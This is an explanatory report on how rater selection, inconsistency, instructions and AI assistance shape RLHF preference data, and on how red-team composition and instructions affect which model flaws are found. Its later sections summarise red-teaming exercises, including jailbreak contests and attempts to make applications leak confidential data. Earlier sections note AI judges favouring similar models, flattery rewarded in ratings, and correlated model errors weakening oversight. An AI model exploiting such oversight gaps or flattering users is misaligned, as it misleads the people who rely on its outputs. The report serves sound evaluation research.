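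Even well-chosen raters can't express their values if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four answers from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed security. In a training experiment on PRISM's prompts, an AI judge stood in for raters who always preferred one kind of value. When it chose among ordinary answers, training hardly moved the models towards that value, even if the answers came from 21 different models. The trained models beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the judge instead chose among answers that a single model had written to represent diverse values. A company that recruits more varied raters may therefore see no change in its model unless it also shows them more varied answers.

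Developers could also adapt models to individual people instead of fitting one model to everybody. *PluriHarms* reports that systems adapted this way predicted people's harm ratings significantly better than systems based on consensus. Personalization would suit matters of taste, but a company still needs a common rule for outputs that could harm someone other than the user.

### Ratings that change on a second asking

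Comparisons between groups are most informative when people's ratings express lasting views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Some people in PRISM rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In about a fifth of 683 such pairs of ratings, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. PluriHarms included prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. Across three such pairs of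 prompts, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent.

Some of this instability is harmless. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. But 18 of the 44 exchanges were small talk, such as greetings and thanks, and few companies need to know people's preferences about those. The reactor example is more worrying because it concerns a serious harm.

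Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the unstable ratings had been random errors in both directions, removing them should have left the average roughly unchanged.

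However, a flipped label isn't necessarily a corrected one. Removing any large set of raters will flip some close votes, so not all of the 18.6 per cent is due to inconsistency. Strict raters might also look consistent simply because someone who gives every dangerous prompt a score of 100 can't vary, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can move in both directions. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove lenient people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

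Inattention is another possible cause, but the inconsistencies reportedly persisted among people who had passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters. A company that filtered its pool this way could therefore make its verdicts considerably stricter while keeping roughly the same mix of ages, sexes and races, and a demographic audit would not reveal the change.

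Demographics predict individual ratings poorly partly because ratings are unstable, and no personal trait can predict an answer that the same person would not repeat. But if half of the variation in ratings is momentary, a trait that explains 2 per cent of all the variation still explains only 4 per cent of the lasting part. Predictions in the 2025 study improved a good deal when they included raters' identifying numbers, so raters do have lasting habits, most of which their demographics don't capture.

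Random answers also make groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men called an answer unsafe. If 30 per cent of each group had no opinion and answered by coin toss, while the rest split as before, the figures would be 57 and 46.5 per cent, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 10.5. Inconsistency could create a false gap if it were more common in one group, since inconsistent raters tend to be lenient. But inconsistency was largely unrelated to demographics in PluriHarms, so it is unlikely to explain most of the differences that other studies have found.

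Small groups are a more serious source of false differences. After poor raters were removed, the American part of DICES had 13 multiracial raters. A few unusual people could shift the average of a group that size, however many conversations each rated. When Maurer and colleagues analysed their two random halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, although the halves had similar demographics and judged the same texts. A company that finds a group difference should check whether it reappears with new raters from the same groups before changing its recruitment.

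Repeating a question won't reveal whether groups understand it the same way, because people can consistently apply different meanings of "helpful". In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, conservatives and liberals who disagreed about emotional awareness may have wanted different things from the model, or they may have understood the term differently despite the written definition. Different preferences are a reason to include both groups in the rater pool, and different interpretations are a reason to rewrite the question. Asking a few raters from each group how they chose their scores would help distinguish the two.

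## How screening, instructions and AI assistants make raters alike

Raters of every age, nationality and political outlook can still judge alike if a company hires only those who pass the same test, or gives them all the same instructions, time limits and software.

### Hiring people who agree

OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 is an unusually well-documented early case. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. It screened applicants mainly by comparing their answers with the researchers' own on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. About half of the contractors were women, 53 per cent were from Southeast Asia and 17 per cent were from the United States. But 75 per cent were under 35, 90 per cent had an undergraduate or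 master's degree, and all had tended to agree with the researchers during screening.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 76 per cent among OpenAI's raters, who were screened for agreement. Anthropic selected its early raters for writing skill, and their rate was 63 per cent. The screening may explain some of the gap, but the two groups also did different tasks. The higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were better, because raters who make the same mistakes also agree often.

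Companies have since become less open. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI chose its raters for GPT-4 and later work. Coyne lists decisions every developer has to make, such as whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers, and whether to check ratings against other raters or against the designers' own labels. Technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

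Some raters are now recruited by profession. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Outlier, a gig-work platform, was trying to recruit journalists. People with the same training are likely to share both knowledge and blind spots, a worthwhile trade-off when the task needs the knowledge, but not every task does. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist who checks AI-generated videos for visual faults and inappropriate content says he feels he is "not using journalism skills at all".

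### What a screening test removes

One reason to screen raters is that some do bad work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor said they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If five independent raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. That falls to 90 per cent if one of them chooses at random, and to 85 per cent if that rater instead picks whichever answer they think is worse.

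Screening also helps a company get the judgments it asked for. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, a rater who keeps overruling the guidelines is doing the job badly, even if their own views are sensible.

But a test of agreement can't distinguish a careless applicant from one who knows more than the designers. If the designers' answers to 100 medical questions include ten mistakes, a pharmacist who gets every question right will score 90, while an applicant who shares all the designers' misconceptions will score 100. With a pass mark of 95, the company rejects the pharmacist. The raters it hires will tend to confirm the ten mistakes, so the company is unlikely to discover them.

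Raters can also disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts. Two labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where AI models agreed least than on those where they agreed most. They were also 10 points more likely to differ on texts that had divided other human annotators than on texts those annotators had labelled unanimously. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the texts rather than from bad workers, and a company that removed the dissenters would make ambiguous texts look clear. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a similar concern about RLHF, where the way developers combine ratings determines which of several acceptable interpretations a model can learn.

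Screening questions with well-established answers can catch people who click at random without penalising anyone for an unusual opinion, but questions about which texts are sensitive select partly for opinion. Selecting for opinion suited InstructGPT, whose raters stood in for the researchers, but it would be a poor way to recruit people whose job is to tell a company what it doesn't know.

### Instructions and working conditions

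Much of what the public knows about current practice comes from contractors and leaked documents. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, with the usernames removed. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. One guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and avoid presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

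When two contractors score a response differently, their summaries could help OpenAI see why. If the summaries also differ, the contractors probably understood the request differently. If the summaries match, the contractors more likely disagree about what makes a good response.

Shared instructions can also correct an error that raters would otherwise have in common. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views, a finding discussed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Recruiting a more varied pool wouldn't remove a preference that most people share, but a rule against rewarding flattery might. However, a bad rule could introduce a shared error just as effectively.

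Contractors ask one another for advice in Slack channels. They may work for different employers, though. A Guardian article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reported that Google buys rating services from several firms, including Accenture and previously Appen. Using several firms could make raters' errors less correlated if the firms train them differently.

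Many of these jobs involve time pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. More than half of those who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87 per cent said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, usually unpaid. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond to a union's survey, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

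Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such conditions could bias preference data. Stress or distressing material might change what raters reward, and if people working under the same conditions all change in the same direction, averaging their ratings might not remove the bias. Their paper presents a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare ordinary answers.

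A company might miss the problem if it checks only how often raters agree. Suppose that raters with enough time to look things up choose the accurate answer 70 per cent of the time, but hurried raters are fooled by a fluent wrong answer and choose the accurate one only 30 per cent of the time. If raters err independently, any two of them will agree on 58 per cent of items in either case. But the majority of a nine-person panel would be right on 90 per cent of items when the raters have enough time and on 10 per cent when they are hurried.

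### Raters who hand the work to AI

A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot. On 22 September 2026, Cox reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. He had seen internal documents and spoken to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. One said that people are caught "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter.

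Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions call unreliable, or to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They must not tell a contractor why they are suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

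These accounts don't show how common the practice is, or whether contractors used AI to choose scores or only to write critiques. A broader survey of academic research, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), covered 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed that several workers' answers were very similar.

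AI use is harder to detect in a bare rating than in written text, because a choice between A and B has no writing style. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with human annotators more often than crowdworkers did. A company that promotes the raters whose labels best match a trusted human standard could therefore end up promoting those who secretly used AI.

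An AI assistant can make a panel less accurate even when it makes every rater more accurate. Suppose five people are each right 75 per cent of the time and err independently. Their majority is then right about 90 per cent of the time. If all five start copying a model that is right 85 per cent of the time, each rater improves, but the majority's accuracy falls to 85 per cent because all five now make the same mistakes.

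Human raters also influence AI raters. According to a WIRED report quoted on Slashdot, the contractor GlobalLogic seemed to be using its human raters to train a Google system that would rate responses automatically and eventually replace the raters. An automatic rater could learn any leanings shared by the people who trained it and apply them to every item it scored.

### Mistakes that AI models share

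Using different chatbots would not make raters fully independent. Abels and Lenaerts asked people and AI models whether news headlines were genuine. In some headlines, the researchers had swapped the demographic groups, so that a true claim about men became a false one about women. They measured similarity with Yule's Q. For two raters, let a be the number of items both get right, d the number both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one of them gets right. Then

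Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 if the raters' errors are unrelated and 1 if one rater also makes every mistake the other makes. It averaged 0.387 for groups of people and 0.855 for groups of models. If every pair had average accuracy and similarity, these values would correspond to lower error correlations (rho), about 0.20 for people and 0.56 for models. By the formula for correlated votes, even a very large panel of people would then be equivalent to at most about five independent people, and a very large panel of models to fewer than two independent models.

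Majority voting raised the models' accuracy from 61 per cent individually to 65.2 per cent. People gained more, going from 55 to 61.1 per cent. Combining the models could also strengthen a bias. Only a minority of them showed a gender bias individually, but their combined answers were significantly biased. The most accurate groups combined the strongest models with randomly chosen people, who corrected some of the models' shared mistakes. When people were mixed with randomly chosen models, small groups fell between the all-human and all-model groups in accuracy, but larger ones overtook both.

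These models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They measured how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusting for the overlap expected by chance. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but another capable model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

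Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If raters secretly rely on one company's chatbot, their ratings could favour that company's models, even on questions where the chatbot makes no factual mistake. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker one's labels, much of the benefit depended on differences between the two models' knowledge. This is another reason for a company to want its human labels to come from people.

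### Suggestions from an AI assistant

Companies can also openly give raters an AI assistant. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects subjective labels. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in short excerpts from community conversations, many of them about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

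Of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, 40 per cent were chosen by at least three of the five raters when they worked without help, and 81 to 87 per cent when they saw the suggestions. The share chosen by all five rose from 8 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. The raters felt more confident but worked no faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they don't seem to have stopped reading.

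The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unaided raters found four excerpts that mentioned basing vaccination decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. The suggestions may have drawn attention to mentions that people had overlooked, but the task has no independent right answers to check this against. The rise in agreement doesn't show that they did, because five people who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is a bad one.

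The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. A company that tests an automatic rater against people who have used it will therefore overestimate how well it matches independent human judgment. Using a different model for the test would not fully solve this, because GPT-4 and Llama, a model from another company, matched each other more closely (0.62) than either matched the unaided raters.

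### Which kinds of help mislead raters

Fact-checking allows a stricter test, because researchers can compare ratings with trusted labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict.

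The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and taking a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised this to 80.6 per cent. A majority vote of five independent people with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, so these raters must have shared many errors even without an assistant.

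The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was 62 per cent or less. It was right on 60.5 per cent of those 280 sentences, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Sending only these sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 per cent. A rater who secretly copied this AI would have beaten the typical human score overall, but would have added nothing to the AI's verdict on the sentences where the company most needed a person.

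Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance, each on a separate group of raters, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table shows how some kinds of assistance affected accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear effect |
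| Verdict only | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments with verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Raters given this help were right more often than unaided raters both when the AI's verdict would have been right (79.3 per cent compared with 71.3) and when it would have been wrong (64.0 per cent compared with 61.5).

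Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, judging 86 per cent of those sentences correctly. But their overall accuracy was not clearly different from that of unaided raters. If it was about the same, they must have been right on only around 45 per cent of the sentences the AI got wrong. That is below half, so a majority vote would tend to repeat the AI's mistakes instead of correcting them.

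Voting still worked well for people who saw only the evidence. In a follow-up with 264 raters, individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time on the difficult sentences, and majorities were right 84.5 per cent of the time. The raters' errors apparently varied enough for voting to help, even though everyone saw the same evidence. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3 per cent.

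The benefit didn't last as raters gained practice. When the researchers later tested the same pool, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 per cent of the full set. Evidence no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new recruits could therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

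### Advice from several AI systems

Two opposing arguments neither misled nor helped Google's raters, but in the debate-judging experiment described earlier, most human judges became more accurate after reading both sides. Another option is to show raters independent advice from several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan to make predictions with help from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each person made 50 predictions and could change each answer after seeing the advice.

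The advisers were small statistical models, each right on exactly 70 per cent of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions. Before seeing advice, people were right 64 per cent of the time. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 per cent. Three advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

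People were much more likely to switch to the majority's answer when all three advisers agreed. The table shows how often they switched after first disagreeing with the majority, and how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Switched: advisers unanimous | Switched: advisers split 2–1 | Kept right answer: advisers unanimous | Kept right answer: advisers split 2–1 |
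|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People were much more willing to stick to a correct answer when a single adviser dissented. The dissent may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers didn't choose when the advisers would agree, and unanimous cases may have differed from split ones in other ways. More disagreement was not always better. With five advisers, people's answers improved after a 4–1 split but not significantly after a 3–2 split, which some people found confusing.

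Trusting a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members err independently. But Goel and colleagues' results suggest that capable AI advisers will often be wrong together, and a rater who sees three matching answers can't tell whether this has happened. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, propose a way to look for it over many items. If n independent advisers are each right with probability p, and q is 1 − p, the probability that at least two of them are on each side is

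1 − p^(n−1) × (nq + p) − q^(n−1) × (np + q).

The formula predicts that nine advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time will disagree visibly on 80 per cent of items, so even a good panel should show disagreement on most items. If a real panel disagrees much less often than the formula predicts, its members may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" and produced it in simulated panels with correlated errors.

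The test would work equally well for human raters, and a company could use it to look for undisclosed AI use in its pool. It would have to allow for some items being harder than others. If raters are right 90 per cent of the time on half the items and 50 per cent on the rest, their average is still 70, but a panel of nine will split on only 59 per cent of items even if nobody copies anyone. The company would therefore need items with trusted answers to estimate accuracy at each level of difficulty. If raters still split less often than expected, the company would have to investigate how they work to find out why. They might, for example, be using the same chatbot, following the same misleading guideline or settling their answers on Slack.

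## Who should be on a red team

A red team needs only one member to find each flaw, so it aims for high coverage, the share of a model's flaws that at least one tester finds.

### The arithmetic of coverage

If ten testers each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, and they notice things independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the team has a 65 per cent chance of finding it. Under majority voting, at least six of the ten would have to notice the flaw, and the team would catch only about one such flaw in 7,000.

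If the ten testers instead form two blocs of five, and the members of each bloc notice exactly the same things, the team has only two independent chances of finding the flaw. The probability of finding it falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The formula for the effective number of raters also gives two, because the average correlation between two of these testers is 0.44.

Counting reports would not reveal the problem. If a model has 100 flaws like this one and each tester notices ten of them on average, either team will submit about 100 reports. The independent testers' reports will cover about 65 different flaws, but the two blocs' reports will cover only 19.

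Variety can't replace the ability to notice a flaw. If ten independent testers each have a 1 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will find it 9.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one specialist with a 10 per cent chance. Some flaws are invisible to anyone without the right training, such as a wrong step in a laboratory procedure that would release a toxic gas. The table compares three teams of ten testing a hypothetical model with flaws in five fields. Only specialists in a field can notice the flaws in that field, and each specialist has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each flaw.

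| Team | Chemical flaws found | Flaws found in each other field |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chemists | 65% | 0% |
| Six chemists and one specialist from each other field | 47% | 10% |
| Two specialists from each field | 19% | 19% |

Which team finds the most flaws depends on what share of them are in chemistry. The evenly mixed team finds the most if that share is below about 24 per cent, the team with six chemists if it is between about 24 and 35 per cent, and the team of ten chemists if it is higher. A company could also weight flaws by the harm they might do, which would favour specialists in the most dangerous fields.

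The ten chemists find so many flaws only because they notice different things. If their training made them all notice the same things, they would find 10 per cent of the chemical flaws, fewer than two chemists who think independently would find.

### Who took part and what they found

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say something harmful. About 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts, so the search was narrower than one would expect from 324 people. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the most common themes were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical conduct such as lying. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned partly from code. Anthropic's own staff found kinds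 of attack that worked but don't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

The pay structure may have narrowed the search further. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused one question with a word or two changed. People from very different backgrounds can search in similar ways if the quickest way to earn money is the same for all of them.

OpenAI has relied more on outside specialists, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It chooses different people for different products. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and biased images mattered more. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without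 being asked, and that DALL-E 3 had gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. The paper doesn't give the number of testers. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, and the outsiders then refine or widen the list.

Critics of in-house teams want outsiders involved from the start. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) summarises their complaints that company testers may know too much about the system, favour the company's own categories of harm over those users would name, and be too alike. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating a test may not increase coverage if the organisers assemble the team in the same way each time.

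Kennedy and colleagues describe a public alternative, an exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open to any adult living in the country. In late 2024, 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software. Kennedy and colleagues report that this team came from a broad range of backgrounds, but choosing top scorers risks the problem seen in Hong and Page's simulation, where the best problem solvers tended to get stuck in the same places.

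For the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited 54 experts from nine Asian countries for their cultural knowledge, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They put everyday questions to four models in English and their own languages, looking for stereotypes. In half a day, they produced 1,335 examples that the organisers' annotators accepted as biased. Gender accounted for 26 per cent of these, the categories "race, religion and ethnicity" and "geography and national identity" for 23 per cent each, and social class for 19 per cent. A later online round with 308 participants added 1,887 accepted examples.

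An outsider might not have thought to look for some of the biases. Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, South Koreans identified physical appearance as a priority, and Vietnamese participants pointed to prejudice against the young. Other biases were hard to recognise without knowing the local stereotypes. When one tester asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, it gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name.

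IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal confidential information. Their backgrounds included AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. Of four broad types of attack, two worked clearly more often in regional languages than in English, one worked about equally well and one worked less often. Vietnamese testers found that an approach that had worked on applications in their own language did not work as well on those in other languages, such as Malay. Speakers of one Asian language may therefore be poor substitutes for speakers of another.

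Open contests can attract a lot of effort. In one contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. About 62,000 succeeded, an average of 64 for each combination of model and behaviour. Many of these were probably variations on the same attacks, so the total is a poor measure of how many different flaws the contestants found.

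### Instructions can matter as much as people

These results may reflect the organisers' instructions rather than the people recruited. For example, the organisers had asked the cultural experts to look for stereotypes, so the results don't establish that cultural experts are good at finding them.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, shows how strongly instructions can direct a search. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation had its own instructions, which specified the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The researchers then sorted samples of conversations by theme from four sources: their own study, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged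 because a chatbot behaved badly. The table gives the share of each sample that fell under five of the 20 themes, calculated from the study's counts.

| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
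| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |

The three red teams barely covered the two themes that made up more than 40 per cent of users' complaints. Part of this gap is harmless, since users also flag answers that are merely useless, and STAR's testers could not upload files. The models' different writing styles may also have affected the sorting into themes. But three teams with quite different members largely missed the same problems, probably because they were all trying to make a model misbehave, while most users just want help.

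In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of instructions directly by using an AI attacker, which they could keep the same throughout. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. The vaguest and the most specific descriptions of a harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples in the instructions also made attacks more successful, while defining the harm made them less successful.

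People may not respond to instructions as an AI attacker does, but the result is a reason not to attribute differences between the Singapore experts' results and those of Anthropic's crowdworkers to who they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a team's composition and its instructions among the things that can significantly change what the team finds, and warns that finding nothing doesn't mean the risk is low.

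### Testers from the groups at risk

Weidinger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often members of a targeted group and outsiders got a model to break its rules. Members seem well suited to testing whether a model will insult their group, because they know the stereotypes. In the study, they made half of the attacks on their group and outsiders made the other half. Members got the model to break some rule in 41 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for outsiders. For the specific rule in their instructions, the figures were 26 per cent for members and 29 per cent for outsiders.

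This doesn't show that members and outsiders are interchangeable. Two groups could each succeed 40 per cent of the time but find entirely different flaws, in which case a company would want both. Outsiders also had instructions that specified which group to target, and this gave them some of the guidance that personal experience might otherwise have provided. Members might have a larger advantage when nobody has named the harm in advance, as with caste in the Singapore exercise.

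Belonging to the targeted group made a clearer difference to how people judged the results. Raters from the group said the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of conversations, compared with 39 per cent for outsiders. The gap was significant for hate speech (50 and 41 per cent) but not for stereotypes (44 and 41 per cent). Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A company that has only a few people from a vulnerable group might therefore learn more by asking them to judge outputs than to write attacks.

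Both jobs expose people to abuse of their own group. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Discomfort can also affect what a team is willing to discuss. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, said it would feel slightly uncomfortable if a male colleague presented work on detecting pornography. So a team may cover such subjects badly even if some members know about them.

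### The missing comparison

None of these exercises compared mixed teams with uniform ones while keeping skill and effort the same. The STAR study comes closest, but it compared individuals. Ganguli and colleagues collected demographic details from 115 of their crowdworkers, but they did so anonymously, so they couldn't link anyone's traits to that person's attacks.

*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), a study of security decisions, offers a rough analogy. Teams played a game in which they could go bust, and 32 per cent of teams with mixed backgrounds did, compared with 28 per cent of uniform teams. That difference could easily be due to chance, and mixed teams didn't score significantly better either. But these teams had to make joint decisions, so one member's good idea could lose out to the others' bad ones, whereas on a red team it would still count.

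A proper test would give every team the same hours, instructions, tools and pay, match the testers on skill, and count how many different flaws each team found. Researchers wouldn't need to assemble real teams if each tester worked alone and the researchers recorded who found what. They could then draw thousands of hypothetical teams from the same pool of testers, as de Oliveira and Nisbett did with crowds of eight. To measure what share of all flaws each team found, they could deliberately plant some in the model beforehand.

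Such a test should include more than demographic traits. Testers could differ in profession, language or search method, any of which might be a better predictor of what they notice than age or sex. In the case studies reviewed by *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), no one had given a crowd of ordinary people both open-ended instructions and generous resources. Crowdworkers may look like poor testers partly because organisers have given them narrow tasks and little time.

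### Judging what testers find

One person can find a failure, but deciding how serious it is raises all the problems of a rating panel. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale, and compared their scores with the attackers' own. Agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' scores raised it to 0.55.

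Testers shouldn't be the final judges of the responses they flag, particularly if they earn points or money for them. In Singapore's first challenge, annotators accepted only 60 per cent of the 2,209 responses that in-person testers flagged. They accepted 67 per cent of those in regional languages and 49 per cent of those in English, which IMDA takes as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English. That may be right, but some of the gap could reflect stricter English judges, because one native speaker per country scored the regional-language responses while people affiliated with IMDA scored the English ones. Having several bilingual raters score both sets would have separated the two explanations.

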